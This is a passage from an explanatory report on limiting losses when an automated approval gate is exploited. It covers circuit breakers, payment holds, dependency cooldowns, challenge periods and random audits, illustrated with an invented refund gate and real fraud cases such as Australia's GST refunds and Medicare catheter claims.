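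A cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, catches slow attacks by adding up small excesses. For the invented class, the operator could allow 50 approvals a day and carry any excess forward:

*S* today = the larger of 0 and (*S* yesterday + today's approvals − 50)

The breaker trips when *S* exceeds 30. On an ordinary day the class receives about 10 fewer approvals than the allowance, so *S* keeps returning to zero. If the exploiter adds 25 copies a day, *S* rises by about 15 a day. It passes 30 by the third day in roughly nine cases out of ten, after at most 75 copies. Chance alone would trip the breaker at most about once in four years across all 250 products.

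An exploiter can still stay below the daily test's threshold. At 10 copies a day he would last about five weeks on average. At five a day he would probably last the full 60 days but get only 300 approvals. The operator also needs to keep the original threshold of 70, because the daily test alone would let a whole day's burst through.

Updating the normal level automatically can undo this protection. Suppose the breaker trips at 1.75 times the daily average for the last 30 days. That average starts at 40 refunds, so the breaker initially trips at 70. An exploiter who makes the total grow by 2% a day never trips it, because the average rises too and the total stays at or below about 1.34 times the average. After 60 days the gate approves 131 refunds a day in this class, 91 of them copies, and has granted about 2,250 wrongful approvals. The operator can prevent this by calculating the normal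 level from an older period that staff have checked for fraud.

### Australia's GST refund fraud

Australian businesses charge goods and services tax (GST) on their sales and reclaim the GST they pay on purchases, so a business that buys more than it sells can receive a refund. The Australian Taxation Office's *Operation Protego* describes how people exploited this by inventing businesses, registering them and lodging false activity statements. Promoters spread the method on social media.

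One man tried the scam in August 2021 with a claim for A$13,158 and had the money within a week. The next month he lodged 46 more claims totalling A$821,279, and the tax office paid those too (Grigg, Chenoweth and Taylor, 2025, *How Australia's tax office lost billions in a simple scam*). An official became suspicious a few weeks later and phoned him, but the case stalled for months. Police found the claims on his phone in April 2022 while searching his home for drugs and guns.

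The tax office had other warnings. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *Australian Taxation Office's Management and Oversight of Fraud Control Arrangements* (2024), tip-offs increased from July 2021, business registrations rose in November, and banks reported more suspicious refunds in December. In January 2022 the tax office introduced two models that scored each refund from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to be incorrect. It later treated scores of 0.8 and above as high risk.

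| Month in 2022 | High-risk refunds |
|---|---|
| January | 9,732 |
| February | 17,084 |
| March | 31,537 |
| April (the tax office stops all of them) | 35,642 |
| May | 19,758 |
| June | 13,027 |
| July | 6,813 |

Until April, the number of refunds that staff acted on depended on how many checks each division had planned, not on how many refunds the models flagged. Staff had opened 17,201 pre-payment checks in all of 2020–21, and the models flagged more than half that number of refunds in January alone. The models were too new for anyone to know how many flags were normal, but a breaker could have compared the number of flagged refunds with the number staff could check. It would probably have tripped in the first month.

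The tax office instead formed a working group in late February. In April a deputy commissioner decided to launch Operation Protego, which stopped every high-risk refund for audit, and the office moved about 470 staff to the work. The office had an incident procedure, but it covered only new kinds of fraud by third parties. The office told the National Audit Office that it had not used the procedure because the fraud came from known risks. The auditors concluded that the tax office had no procedure for a large-scale fraud.

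The Australian Taxation Office's *Statement on ABC Four Corners story* (2025) says that the law then required the agency to pay refunds within 14 days and that a court ruling prevented it from holding them merely to investigate for longer. Accounting Times' *ATO mulls delaying GST refunds to weed out bogus claims* reports that the commissioner told senators this left about eight days for a decision. But the agency stopped all high-risk refunds in April 2022 under the same law, so the deadline alone does not explain why it waited three months.

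The audit office reported that more than 57,000 people took part. By June 2023, the tax office had stopped A$2.7 billion in suspect refunds and raised A$2.0 billion in liabilities. By the end of August, it had recovered A$123 million, about 6% of the liabilities. These totals do not measure how much the stop saved. About 30% of participants tried a second time and 10% a third, so the A$2.7 billion can include several attempts by the same person. The drop in high-risk refunds after April also followed a public warning in May and the cancellation of many registrations, so the stop may not have caused all of it.

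The amount lost is uncertain as well. Grigg and colleagues cite a tax office estimate that A$850 million had been lost by the time the operation began. The Australian Taxation Office's *Correcting the record on Operation Protego* (2023) puts the cost at A$1.2 billion to June 2022, and The New Daily (2023) reported A$1.6 billion in fraudulent payments. Some of the increase may be money paid after the stop began, and some may be earlier fraud that auditors found later.

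Recovery has remained slow. By July 2025 the tax office had recovered A$96 million and banks had recovered another A$64 million by freezing accounts, according to Grigg and colleagues, who may count recoveries differently from the auditors. Courts had convicted 178 people by 30 June 2026, according to the Australian Taxation Office's *Convictions continue to climb for Operation Protego* (2026). The tax office has agreed to prepare a large-scale fraud response with defined triggers, and it now runs more checks on new registrations. The audit office lists a follow-up audit only as a possibility.

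### Copies that do not look alike

A breaker that compares text would have missed much of the Australian fraud. The tax office's sentencing summaries include people who claimed to restore antique furniture, run a dental laboratory or clean crime scenes. Generative AI can also reword every claim. "My lamp was in pieces when I opened the box" shares no three-word sequence with "The lamp arrived broken", although both make the same complaint.

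The operator should therefore compare approvals by something the exploit cannot vary. As with velocity limits, this is often the account that receives the money. In a separate Australian fraud, criminals redirected other people's tax refunds to their own bank accounts and took more than A$500 million between July 2021 and February 2023. Most payments were below A$5,000 and the tax office's monitoring did not flag them, according to The Conversation's *The $500 million ATO fraud highlights flaws in the myGov ID system*. A threshold on payment size does not help against this kind of fraud, but a count of refunds per bank account could reveal accounts that the thieves used repeatedly. The Inspector-General of Taxation's *Tax Identification (TaxID) Fraud* (2024) calls the integrity of bank accounts critical to preventing and detecting such fraud. It also reports concerns that fraudsters could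 change a taxpayer's bank details and then claim a refund without anyone noticing, so a breaker could group refunds that follow a recent change of account.

Payee matching works less well when thousands of people use their own accounts, as many did in the GST fraud. Their claims all passed because the tax office paid refunds to newly registered or reactivated businesses without asking for proof of their purchases. One supposed beauty salon reported over A$4.4 million in purchases and about A$450,000 in sales.

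Suppose the exploiter at the invented gate spreads the 500 daily copies over all 250 products. Each product gets only two extra claims a day, so no product's breaker trips. But the operator can also count approvals in which the shop's sales record was unavailable and the gate relied on a photograph instead. If there are normally 40 such approvals a day and every copy passes this way, the exploit raises the count to 540, and a threshold of 70 again stops it after about 65 copies.

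To group approvals by why they passed, the gate has to record which checks it ran on each submission and what they returned. A language model's written explanation is less reliable for grouping, because it may differ each time the model makes the same mistake. The groups will also include honest people. Real start-ups often buy equipment before they sell anything, and the Australian Taxation Office's *Statement on ANAO GST performance audit* (2024) stresses that they need their refunds quickly.

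### Honest claims frozen in California

California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits, suspended 1.4 million accounts around New Year's Eve 2020, ABC10 reported. The EDD suspended claims that had been flagged, rather than using a breaker that trips on a sudden rise, but the effect was the same for people whose payments stopped.

California's Employment Development Department (EDD) and a contractor identified 1.1 million claims as potentially fraudulent. According to a state report quoted in CalMatters' *How California mistreated its working families* (2022), the claimants received no warning and had to verify their identity or permanently lose their accounts. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2022) found that more than 600,000 of the claims were legitimate and that those claimants missed weeks of payments. In Australia, by contrast, 89% of the checks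 completed before payment in 2022–23 led to a result such as an adjustment or penalty.

California's suspension also missed tighter clusters. The California State Auditor (2021) found that EDD had linked 26,000 addresses to suspicious claims but had stopped payments at only 10,000. One address that remained open had 80 claims and had received more than $300,000. Many claims at one address can be innocent, as in a large block of flats, but a cluster like this gives investigators something specific to check.

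A year later EDD froze about 345,000 disability claims linked to 27,000 medical providers. Jefferson Public Radio's *California besieged with more unemployment fraud attempts* (2022) reported that EDD suspected 98% of the providers of fraud and that 485 had verified their identity. Those 485 are just under 2% of the total, so the 98% may just be the providers that had not yet verified.

Failing to respond to an identity check is weak evidence of fraud. In February 2021, about 409,000 of the unemployment claimants had verified their identity and 454,000 had never opened the email that asked them to, according to Pacific Coast Business Times. More than 600,000 claims later proved legitimate, so at least 190,000 honest claimants had not yet completed the check.

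A sudden rise can be a much clearer signal. In early May 2022, EDD received an estimated 47,000 suspicious claims in a period when it would normally expect about 7,000 applications in total. Lightman reported that EDD did not pay them, preventing a possible loss of up to $560 million. The agency still expected the surge to make things harder for legitimate claimants and perhaps delay their payments.

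### Tripping a breaker on purpose

An attacker can trip the breaker deliberately to stop other people's refunds. If the breaker counts submissions, 70 worthless forms are enough to close a class. Counting only approvals makes this harder, because the attacker then needs claims that the gate accepts. He may still find it worthwhile, for example to embarrass a competitor or to keep reviewers busy while he uses an exploit in another class. Repeated trips may also persuade a tired operator to raise the threshold.

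Applying a breaker to a narrow class of approvals limits the harm to honest customers when it trips. Closing one product at the invented gate affects about 40 of them a day. If the operator also had a breaker for the whole gate that tripped at 10,400 approvals, 500 extra claims would normally be enough to close the gate to all 10,000 honest customers. Instead of closing, the gate could send later submissions to a stricter check, as it does with those above a velocity limit, but without enough reviewers this would in practice suspend approvals.

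### Who may resume approvals

If the breaker reopened automatically every midnight, the exploiter at the invented gate could get another 65 approvals each day, or about 3,900 in 60 days, for a loss of $3.9 million. The breaker would then be a velocity limit of 70 approvals a day. A person should reopen the class, and the operator should decide in advance who. Someone whose bonus depends on fast payment is a poor choice to decide alone. The National Audit Office recommended that the tax office clearly assign authority both to start a rapid response and to end it.

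A reviewer should first find out why the count rose by checking a few approvals picked at random. In the sudden attack, 65 of the 70 approvals are copies, so a single pick has a 93% chance of being one. In the slow attack, perhaps 25 of a day's 65 approvals are copies, and ten picks have a more than 99% chance of including at least one. To check them, the reviewer needs evidence that the gate did not have, such as confirmation from the carrier by phone.

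If the reviewer finds an exploit, staff can correct the gate and then test it on the old copies, altered versions of them, and a set of honest claims. The class is ready to reopen when the gate rejects the copies and still accepts the honest claims. A temporary cap of 50 approvals a day would limit the loss if the correction were incomplete. If the rise came from a faulty batch of lamps, the operator can reopen the class at once with a higher threshold.

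The operator also has to decide what happens if nobody finishes the review. Since July 2025, the Australian Taxation Office has had 30 days to notify a business that it is retaining a high-risk refund, and it releases the money on day 31 if it has sent no notice, according to its page *We have more time to notify of retained BAS refunds*. This protects honest businesses from an indefinite wait, and the office pays interest on legitimate refunds it keeps for more than 14 days. But if a copied fraud produces more refunds than staff can review in time, the office will pay the fraudulent refunds they haven't reached.

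## Holds and delayed finality

A circuit breaker that trips at the 70th approval still lets about 65 copies of the exploit through, and the operator of the hypothetical gate must then try to recover $65,000. If the gate paid each refund three days after approving it, that money would still be in the shop's account when the breaker tripped, and staff could cancel the payments. Such a hold delays finality, the point after which nobody can easily undo an approval.

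### Ways to postpone finality

To avoid making everyone wait for the whole amount, an operator can pay most of a claim immediately and hold the rest for a while, or pay in full and reserve the right to take the money back. It can also use a challenge period, in which it announces each approval and lets outsiders object before the approval takes effect.

| Arrangement | What an honest applicant gets at first | What the operator can still save |
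|---|---|---|
| Hold before any effect | Nothing | The full value of approvals still on hold |
| Keeping back part of the value | Most of the money | The part kept back |
| Reversible approval | All of the money, provisionally | Whatever the recipient has not moved out of reach |
| Challenge period | Usually nothing until the period ends | Approvals that somebody successfully disputes |

Suppose the invented gate pays 80% of each $1,000 refund at once and the other 20% after 30 days. If the exploit ends on day 60, the gate still holds $200 from each of the 15,000 copies from the last 30 days, or $3 million. A three-day hold on the full amount would have kept only $1.5 million. But if the exploit ends after two days, the three-day hold saves the entire $1 million, while holding back 20% saves $200,000.

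How much money reversible approvals recover depends on how quickly the exploiter moves it. If the shop's bank could take back a tenth of what it had paid in the previous 30 days, it would recover $1.5 million without delaying any honest applicant. But honest recipients could not be sure the money was theirs, and some might have spent it before a mistaken reversal. Reversal is almost useless for software, because deleting a malicious package from a repository does not undo what its code has already done on other people's computers.

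### What a hold saves

Let *H* be the length of the hold and *T* the stopping time, both in days. A copy approved on day *t* takes effect on day *t* + *H*. If the operator ends the exploit on day *T* and cancels every copy that is still pending, only the copies approved before day *T* − *H* have cost anything:

Loss = *k* × *p* × *v* × (*T* − *H*), or zero if *H* is at least as long as *T*

If the exploit lasts longer than three days, a three-day hold at the hypothetical gate keeps 1,500 wrongful approvals from costing money, which saves $1.5 million. Over 60 days, the number of wrongful approvals that cost money falls from 30,000 to 28,500.

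| Stopping time | Loss with no hold | 1-day hold | 3-day hold | 7-day hold | 14-day hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | $1.0 million | $0.5 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 5 days | $2.5 million | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | $0 | $0 |
| 14 days | $7.0 million | $6.5 million | $5.5 million | $3.5 million | $0 |
| 60 days | $30.0 million | $29.5 million | $28.5 million | $26.5 million | $23.0 million |

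A hold therefore prevents little of the loss without fast detection. It prevents somewhat more if the exploit spreads, because a larger share of the copies are recent. If the number of daily copies starts at 500 and doubles every 20 days, the last three of the 60 days contain about 11,400 of the 101,000 copies, so a three-day hold prevents 11% of the loss instead of 5%.

A short hold that staff can extend is much better than a longer fixed one, because it lets them freeze pending payments before they understand the exploit. The check in the earlier example catches 0.8% of copies. Its first catch comes after about six hours, and staff need another 14 days to close the gap. With a fixed three-day hold, payments start leaving on day three, and the gate loses about $5.6 million before staff close the gap. With a one-day hold that staff extend for the whole class at the first catch, the gate loses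 nothing in 98% of cases. The early suspicion can come from a random audit or from a breaker that counts similar approvals.

The formula also assumes that the hold does not delay discovery. If the outsider who tipped off the invented gate's operators on day 60 had noticed only because money was reaching the exploiter, a three-day hold would delay the tip to day 63, and the loss would again be the full $30 million. The Ronin bridge's team learned of the 2022 theft when a user could not withdraw money from the bridge. A hold on the thieves' withdrawals would have kept the money in the bridge, and the user would have had no problem to report. A hold therefore gains time only for checks that can find a bad approval before it takes effect.

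### Medicare's catheter claims

Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, delays all payments briefly and payments to suspected fraudsters for longer. Under its standard rules, the contractors that process its claims may not pay an electronic claim until the 14th day after they receive it. They owe interest if they have not paid a properly completed claim within 30 days. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, can suspend payments to a supplier when it has a credible allegation of fraud against them. Contractors continue to process the supplier's claims and calculate what Medicare would owe, but the government keeps the money during the investigation.

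CMS used these powers against what prosecutors call the largest health care fraud they have ever charged. According to CMS's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (2025), a criminal organisation allegedly bought dozens of medical supply companies through straw owners, then used stolen identities to claim $10.6 billion from Medicare for urinary catheters and other equipment. Prosecutors charged 19 people in the investigation, called Operation Gold Rush.

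About $4.45 billion of the claims became due for payment, and the authorities stopped all but about $41 million, or 0.9%. CMS's *Urinary Catheter Case Study* lists calls from patients among the early warnings. In early 2023 CMS noticed a rise in catheter billing by 15 companies that had recently changed owners, and it found that no doctor had ordered the catheters and no patient had received them. Patients could learn of the claims and report the fraud before Medicare paid, so the payment delay did not postpone their warnings.

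By itself, the two-week wait would have delayed the loss and saved only the last two weeks of payments. But it gave CMS time to suspend payments before much money had left, and the suspensions held back the rest for as long as the inquiry lasted. CMS says legitimate suppliers felt no impact. Honest patients were affected, however, because the agency had to replace hundreds of thousands of Medicare numbers.

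Private supplemental insurers, which cover the share of a bill that Medicare leaves to the patient, paid about $900 million on the catheter claims, 22 times as much as Medicare did. CMS does not explain the difference, but the usual claims procedure may. Medicare's contractors forward processed claims to the supplemental insurer, which pays its share because Medicare has found the claim payable. Suspending Medicare's own payment does not reverse that finding, so an insurer could receive a claim that appeared approved even though Medicare was not paying it.

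The amounts fit this explanation. Medicare normally pays 80% of the approved price of such equipment, so $4.45 billion from Medicare implies a patients' share of about $1.1 billion, and the insurers paid roughly four-fifths of that. By the time of the charges, investigators had seized only about $27.7 million of the proceeds, 3% of what Medicare and the insurers had paid.

A hold therefore has to cover every action that an approval triggers. If the invented gate held refunds for three days but its warehouse sent a replacement lamp as soon as it received an approval, an exploiter could still collect lamps. The operator can prevent this by withholding the decision from other parties until the hold ends, or by marking it as provisional and requiring them to wait too.

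### Waiting before installing new software

Most programs rely on packages, which are pieces of code that other people publish in registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A package manager installs them, and bots such as GitHub's Dependabot propose an update when a new version appears. If attackers steal a maintainer's password and publish a malicious version, these tools can spread it to thousands of projects. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* describes how an attacker did this in September 2025 with chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages that together had more than 2 billion downloads a week. npm removed the malicious versions after roughly two hours, but automated tools could easily have picked them up by then.

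A project can protect itself by refusing any dependency version that has been public for less than a set number of days. William Woodruff, a security engineer, argued for this in November 2025 and called the wait a dependency cooldown, according to Willison (2026). Eight of the ten attacks Woodruff reviewed had a window of opportunity of less than a week, so a seven-day hold would have kept them out of any project that observed it.

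A larger study suggests that a one-day wait would be enough to block most attacks of this type. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 incidents between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, or 88%. The sample included only one or two packages from campaigns that hit many. Some details also came from advisories and later write-ups because the registries had deleted the releases.

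The share is lower across a wider range of attacks. daniakash.pages.dev's *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, a developer's blog post, covers 21 well-known incidents and finds that a seven-day wait would have blocked 11, shortened two and made no difference to eight. Of the 11, six lasted 12 hours or less and at least two more ended within two days. One lasted about five days, so a three-day wait would not have blocked it. Several of the eight did not involve a package registry. GitHub cites a review of 21 incidents from the same years in support of its own policy. This appears to be the same review, so the two should not count as separate evidence.

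All these reviews leave out undiscovered attacks, so they may overstate how often a wait works. An attack that stays hidden for a year is less likely to appear in them than one noticed in an afternoon.

Until 2026, most projects had to set their own waiting period, and few did. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, ten months after GitHub made the cooldown setting generally available, 135 (9%) had adopted it, most commonly with a seven-day wait. None dropped it entirely, which suggests that the wait was tolerable. One further project had misspelled the setting's name, so its four-day wait never took effect.

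Several tools have since made waiting the default. Version 11 of pnpm, a package manager for JavaScript, waits one day before installing a new release, although Santos-Grueiro notes that this default accepts a newer version if no older one fits. On 14 July 2026, GitHub announced in *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) that Dependabot would wait three days before proposing an ordinary update. npm and pip, the standard package managers for JavaScript and Python, added optional waits in the first months of 2026.

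Security companies disagree about how long a hold should last. Datadog calls 12 hours an aggressive minimum and a week the usual advice. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) reports that the company's own one-week hold causes its developers very little friction. Semgrep had to exempt its internal packages so that colleagues wouldn't wait a week for each other's changes, and it lets developers add further exemptions themselves. This keeps the hold tolerable, but it also lets one developer in a hurry remove the protection from a package.

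### Urgent fixes and missing testers

Some new versions fix a security hole that attackers are already using, and waiting to install them leaves the hole open. *Dependency cooldowns considered harmful*, an engineer's essay, argues that imposing the same wait for every update guards against a rare danger but hinders the tools that deal with a common one. Dependabot exempts security updates from the wait and proposes them immediately.

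An exemption works only if somebody has identified the release as a security fix. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) measured the time between the release of a fix and GitHub's review of the matching advisory, the public notice of the vulnerability. The median was 2 days for advisories that began in a project's own GitHub repository and 28 days for those from the US government's vulnerability database. If the exemption starts with the review, it shortens a three-day wait to two days for the typical fix in the first group. Fixes in the second group usually wait the full three days, because their reviews come weeks later.

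Three days is short compared with other delays. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which examined the Maven registry for Java packages, found that when a fix appears before the vulnerability becomes public, projects usually fail to install it in time because they update on a routine schedule. Projects that used Dependabot's ordinary version updates tended to adopt fixes soonest. The bot now delays those updates, so the default slows the most prompt projects but makes little difference to those already months behind.

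Letting a release skip the queue because it looks like a legitimate fix would be risky. Santos-Grueiro tested a pnpm policy that blocks a version when the evidence of how it was published is weaker than for an earlier version. With the policy on, 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded npm packages failed to install, 14 of them because of a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. No variant of the policy could distinguish a recent fix like this from an attack. An operator should therefore base an exemption on something the release's publisher does not control, such as an advisory that someone else has reviewed.

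The other main objection is that waiting works only while other people don't wait. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, a blog essay, argues that people who install new versions immediately serve as unpaid testers for everyone else. If they waited too, it says, the malicious code would do the same damage a week later. Woodruff replied to a similar comment on Hacker News, in an exchange reported by InfoQ's *GitHub Introduces Default "Cooldown" Policy for Dependabot Version Updates* (2026). He said that the method relies on companies that scan new packages for malicious code, not on users becoming victims.

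Both can be right about different attacks. If everyone waits seven days and a scanner recognises a malicious version on its first day, the registry removes it before anybody installs it. If the only sign is that customers' money disappears, the wait delays the theft by a week without preventing it. Scanners examine every new package whether or not anyone installs it, which supports Woodruff's reply, but none of these sources measures what share of attacks scanners find before the first victim does.

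Attackers can also adapt by publishing code that does nothing suspicious until the wait is over. Datadog expects patient attackers to do this as waiting becomes common, and notes that malicious code takes longer to discover if it does not run on installation. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* accepts a short wait as a fallback but points out that waiting does not identify malicious behaviour. The point is sound, though Sonatype has an interest in making it because it sells a product that inspects releases.

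The free-rider essay proposes moving the wait to the registry. New versions would enter a queue where scanners and volunteers could inspect them before the public could install them, much as the Debian operating system holds new packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing version. This would protect people who had never changed a setting. The registry could also tell all of a project's maintainers that a new version was waiting, so a maintainer whose password was stolen would learn of a release he had not made. The warning would arrive before any harm and would not require anyone to recognise the code as malicious.

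### Challenge periods

Optimistic rollups are blockchain systems designed around objections from outsiders. They process transactions away from a main blockchain, such as Ethereum, to make them cheaper, and the main blockchain accepts their results unless someone disputes them. The challenge period is typically about seven days. In outline, it works like this:

1. The rollup's operator processes a batch of transactions and publishes the data and the claimed result on the main blockchain.
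2. Anyone can recompute the result from the published data.
3. Someone who gets a different answer lodges an objection, usually with a deposit that they lose if they are wrong.
4. The two sides narrow their disagreement down to a single small step of the calculation, and the main blockchain performs that step to decide who is right.
5. If nobody has objected successfully by the end of the period, the result becomes final and users can withdraw their money.

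A computer can recheck a batch in far less than seven days. The rest of the period is a safety margin in case the checker's computer fails or an attacker floods the main blockchain to keep the objection out. In the loss formula, *T* is normally minutes or hours and *H* is a week, so a false result should cause no loss. One honest checker is enough, whereas a panel that decides by majority needs most of its verifiers to be right.

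But at least one honest checker has to be watching. If nobody ever publishes a false result, checkers spend money on computers and earn nothing from objections, so each may leave the work to the others. Rollups reduce this free-rider problem by rewarding successful challengers, and companies with a lot of money in the system have their own reasons to check. Deposits discourage people from blocking honest withdrawals with false objections.

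Users who do not want to wait a week can often sell their withdrawal to an intermediary, who pays them at once for a small fee and collects the money when the period ends. The intermediary takes on the risk of a false result, but this risk is small because the intermediary can recompute the result before paying.

A refund gate cannot copy all of this. A rollup's inputs are public, and any dispute can be settled by calculation. With a refund, a stranger cannot tell whether a customer's lamp arrived broken, and the shop should not publish her claim. The person in whose name a claim was made is the outsider most likely to know that it is false. The patients who called Medicare about catheters they had never ordered were in effect challenging those claims, although nobody had designed a challenge period for them.

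Suppose the exploiter at the invented gate uses real customers' names, and the gate notifies each customer three days before it pays. If one in 100 customers reads the notice and objects, and each objection cancels only that customer's refund, the gate saves 1% of the loss. If the first objection freezes all refunds in the class, the shop still has nearly all the money when the freeze begins. On average, that objection comes from the 100th copy, about five hours into the attack plus the time the customer takes to reply. The notice must go to an address the shop had on file before the claim, since an exploiter who could change the address would receive the notice instead. Notices don't stop customers who make false claims in their own names.

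### What the waiting costs

The number of approvals on hold equals the daily number multiplied by the length of the hold in days. The hypothetical gate approves 10,000 honest applicants a day, so a three-day hold keeps 30,000 of their approvals pending at any time. Over a year, honest applicants wait a combined total of nearly 11 million days.

The hold saves little compared with what it costs honest applicants. However long the exploit lasts, a three-day hold saves at most three days of losses from copies, or $1.5 million. If an exploit appears once in ten years, this is $150,000 a year, or about 1.4 cents for each day that an honest applicant waits. If honest refunds also average $1,000, interest at 5% costs each applicant about 14 cents a day, ten times as much, and some applicants need the money for rent.

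A hold on everything would save enough to cover the lost interest only if the exploiter could send at least 5,000 copies a day. This threshold is the same for any hold shorter than the exploit's duration, because the savings and the lost interest grow in the same proportion. Blanket holds therefore suit gates that can lose money very quickly. In 2013, thieves took $40 million from cash machines in ten hours. A three-day hold on withdrawals would have prevented this, but customers would not use a machine that made them wait three days for cash. Crypto bridges and software registries are better candidates, since many of their users can wait.

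From 14 April 2025, the US Social Security Administration placed a broad hold on benefit claims made by telephone, delaying them for up to three business days while software checked them for signs of fraud. According to an internal memo published by Democracy Forward (2026), a legal advocacy group, the hold reduced field offices' ability to process these claims on time by 25% and produced "no appreciable results in terms of actual fraud".

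Accounts of how much fraud the check found differ slightly. The memo records no flagged case with a high probability of fraud. Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025), citing an internal document from the same period, reports two such cases among more than 110,000 claims, both unconfirmed. The two documents may reflect different dates or ways of counting. If the count of two is correct, honest claimants waited a combined total of up to 165,000 business days for each suspicious claim.

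The SSA ended the hold on 17 May, after about a month, according to *Social Security Drops 3-Day Hold on Benefit Claims by Phone* from AARP, an organisation for older Americans. Pending claims for retirement, survivor and Medicare benefits had risen from 364,277 in September 2024 to 597,022 in April 2025. The hold can explain only a small part of that increase because it began in mid-April. An official of the employees' union told AARP that staff shortages were the biggest factor, while the agency pointed to record numbers of people reaching retirement age and a new law that had extended benefits.

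The agency kept the fraud check and dropped only the wait. The software had flagged fewer than 1% of the claims, so holding only flagged claims would have delayed at most about 1,100 people instead of 110,000. A hold may work better on changes to the bank account that receives a benefit than on new claims. In Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud*, a spokesperson said that new tools had flagged more than 20,000 Social Security numbers in about a month because callers requesting such a change failed a security check. The agency estimated that these tools had saved $19.9 million, partly because up to 72% of the people it flagged never tried again. Some of them may have been honest people who gave up, so the saving could be smaller.

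The invented gate can narrow its hold in a similar way. About 40 honest refunds a day are approved on a photograph alone because the shop's sales record is unavailable. If the exploit depends on that route, a 14-day hold on these refunds prevents payment on up to 7,000 copies, or $7 million, and keeps only 560 honest refunds pending at a time. With one exploit every ten years, the saving is about $3.42 for each day that an honest applicant waits, 250 times as much as with the three-day hold on everyone. However, the operator has to choose which class of refunds to hold before the attack, and an exploiter who finds a way past the sales record check will be paid without delay.

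## Random audits after approval

Random audits are thorough checks of approvals chosen by chance after the gate has granted them. They can find exploits that nobody suspects, including ones that a hold on refunds approved from a photograph would miss. At the invented gate, a program could pick one approval in a hundred at random. An auditor would then look up the original sale, ask the carrier whether the lamp came back and phone the customer. The audit does not delay the refund, though an honest customer may have to answer questions.

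### Random samples and risk scores

Many operators already review approvals, but they pick the ones with high risk scores. Medicare uses both risk-based reviews and random audits. According to ExecutiveGov's *Messick*, CMS runs more than 300 models that raise an alert when a provider's activity is unusual, and investigators follow up. MedPAC (2026), which advises Congress on Medicare, lists the contractors who investigate suspicious claims separately from the programme that measures the error rate.

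Reviewing high-scoring cases usually finds more fraud per case than random audits do, but it only finds fraud that raises the score. If the example gate's model gives high scores to accounts with many refunds, and the exploiter uses each account once, every copy gets a low score and nobody reviews it. A random audit of 1% of approvals would still include about five of the day's 500 copies, because selection doesn't depend on the score.

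Random selection also gives an unbiased estimate of the gate's error rate. If reviewers draw 100 approvals at random and find two wrongful ones, they can estimate that 2% of all approvals are wrongful. They couldn't estimate the overall rate from the 100 approvals with the highest scores, even if they found 40 wrongful ones, because those approvals may differ from the rest. The operator can still audit some groups more heavily, provided that every approval has a known chance of selection. For example, if reviewers audit a random 10% of large refunds and 1% of small ones, they count each wrongful approval they find as ten for large refunds and 100 for small ones.

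To measure wrongful refusals, the operator has to audit a sample of refused submissions as well as approved ones. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this in *DreamLedger* for a gate that decides whether a robot may rely on its own predictions. Randomised audits confirmed that the predictions the gate refused failed more often.

### Audit speed and sample size

Suppose the operator of the invented gate audits 1% of approvals and an auditor recognises a copy of the exploit 80% of the time. Each copy then has a 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 chance of being caught, the same as in the first-catch example, so the first catch comes on average at the 125th copy. But if each audit takes five days, the gate approves another 2,500 copies before anyone knows the result.

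With *s* as the share of approvals audited, *r* as the chance that an auditor recognises a copy, *k* as the copies per day and *D* as the days an audit takes,

Wrongful approvals ≈ 1/(*s* × *r*) + *k* × *D*

This assumes that the operator suspends the affected class as soon as the first bad result arrives. Each day of delay adds 500 copies.

| Share audited | Days per audit | Copies before the first catch | Copies during the audit | Total |
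|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 125 | 2,500 | 2,625 |
| 2% | 5 | 63 | 2,500 | 2,563 |
| 10% | 5 | 13 | 2,500 | 2,513 |
| 1% | 2.5 | 125 | 1,250 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,250 | 500 | 1,750 |

Doubling the sample prevents about 62 wrongful approvals, while halving the delay before an audit result prevents 1,250. Auditing one approval in a thousand with a result the next day prevents more wrongful approvals than auditing one in ten with a result after five days. An operator with a fixed number of auditors should therefore have them finish a few cases quickly before adding more to the queue.

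Halving the audit delay prevents more wrongful approvals than doubling the sample only when an exploit is copied more than about 25 times a day. At 25 copies a day, each change prevents about 62 wrongful approvals, and at lower rates a larger sample helps more. With 10 copies a day, a 1% sample has a 99% chance of catching at least one copy in 60 days, but a 0.1% sample has only a 38% chance.

A 1% sample means about 100 audits a day, nearly all of them on honest customers. If the exploit appears once in ten years, the audits reduce the average loss by about $2.7 million a year, or $75 per audit. A 0.1% sample saves almost as much in total, or about $720 per audit. Against this exploit, the additional 90 audits a day save about $3.40 each, so whether to run them depends on how much the operator fears slower exploits.

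All these figures depend on the 80% recognition rate. If auditors only look again at the photograph that fooled the gate, they might recognise none of the copies, however large the sample.

### What a clean audit leaves open

Suppose auditors check 300 randomly chosen approvals and find nothing wrong. If a share *q* of all approvals is wrongful and auditors recognise every case, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *q* is just under 1%. At 95% confidence, the operator can therefore rule out only rates above about 1%. A 1% rate would mean 10,000 wrongful approvals in a million, or $10 million at $1,000 each. The rule of three approximates this limit for any clean sample as three divided by the number of approvals checked.

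If auditors recognise only 80% of bad approvals, the upper limit on the bad-approval rate rises to about 1.24%. Even with perfect auditors, lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases, and 0.01% takes about 30,000, which would occupy the hypothetical gate's auditors for 300 days.

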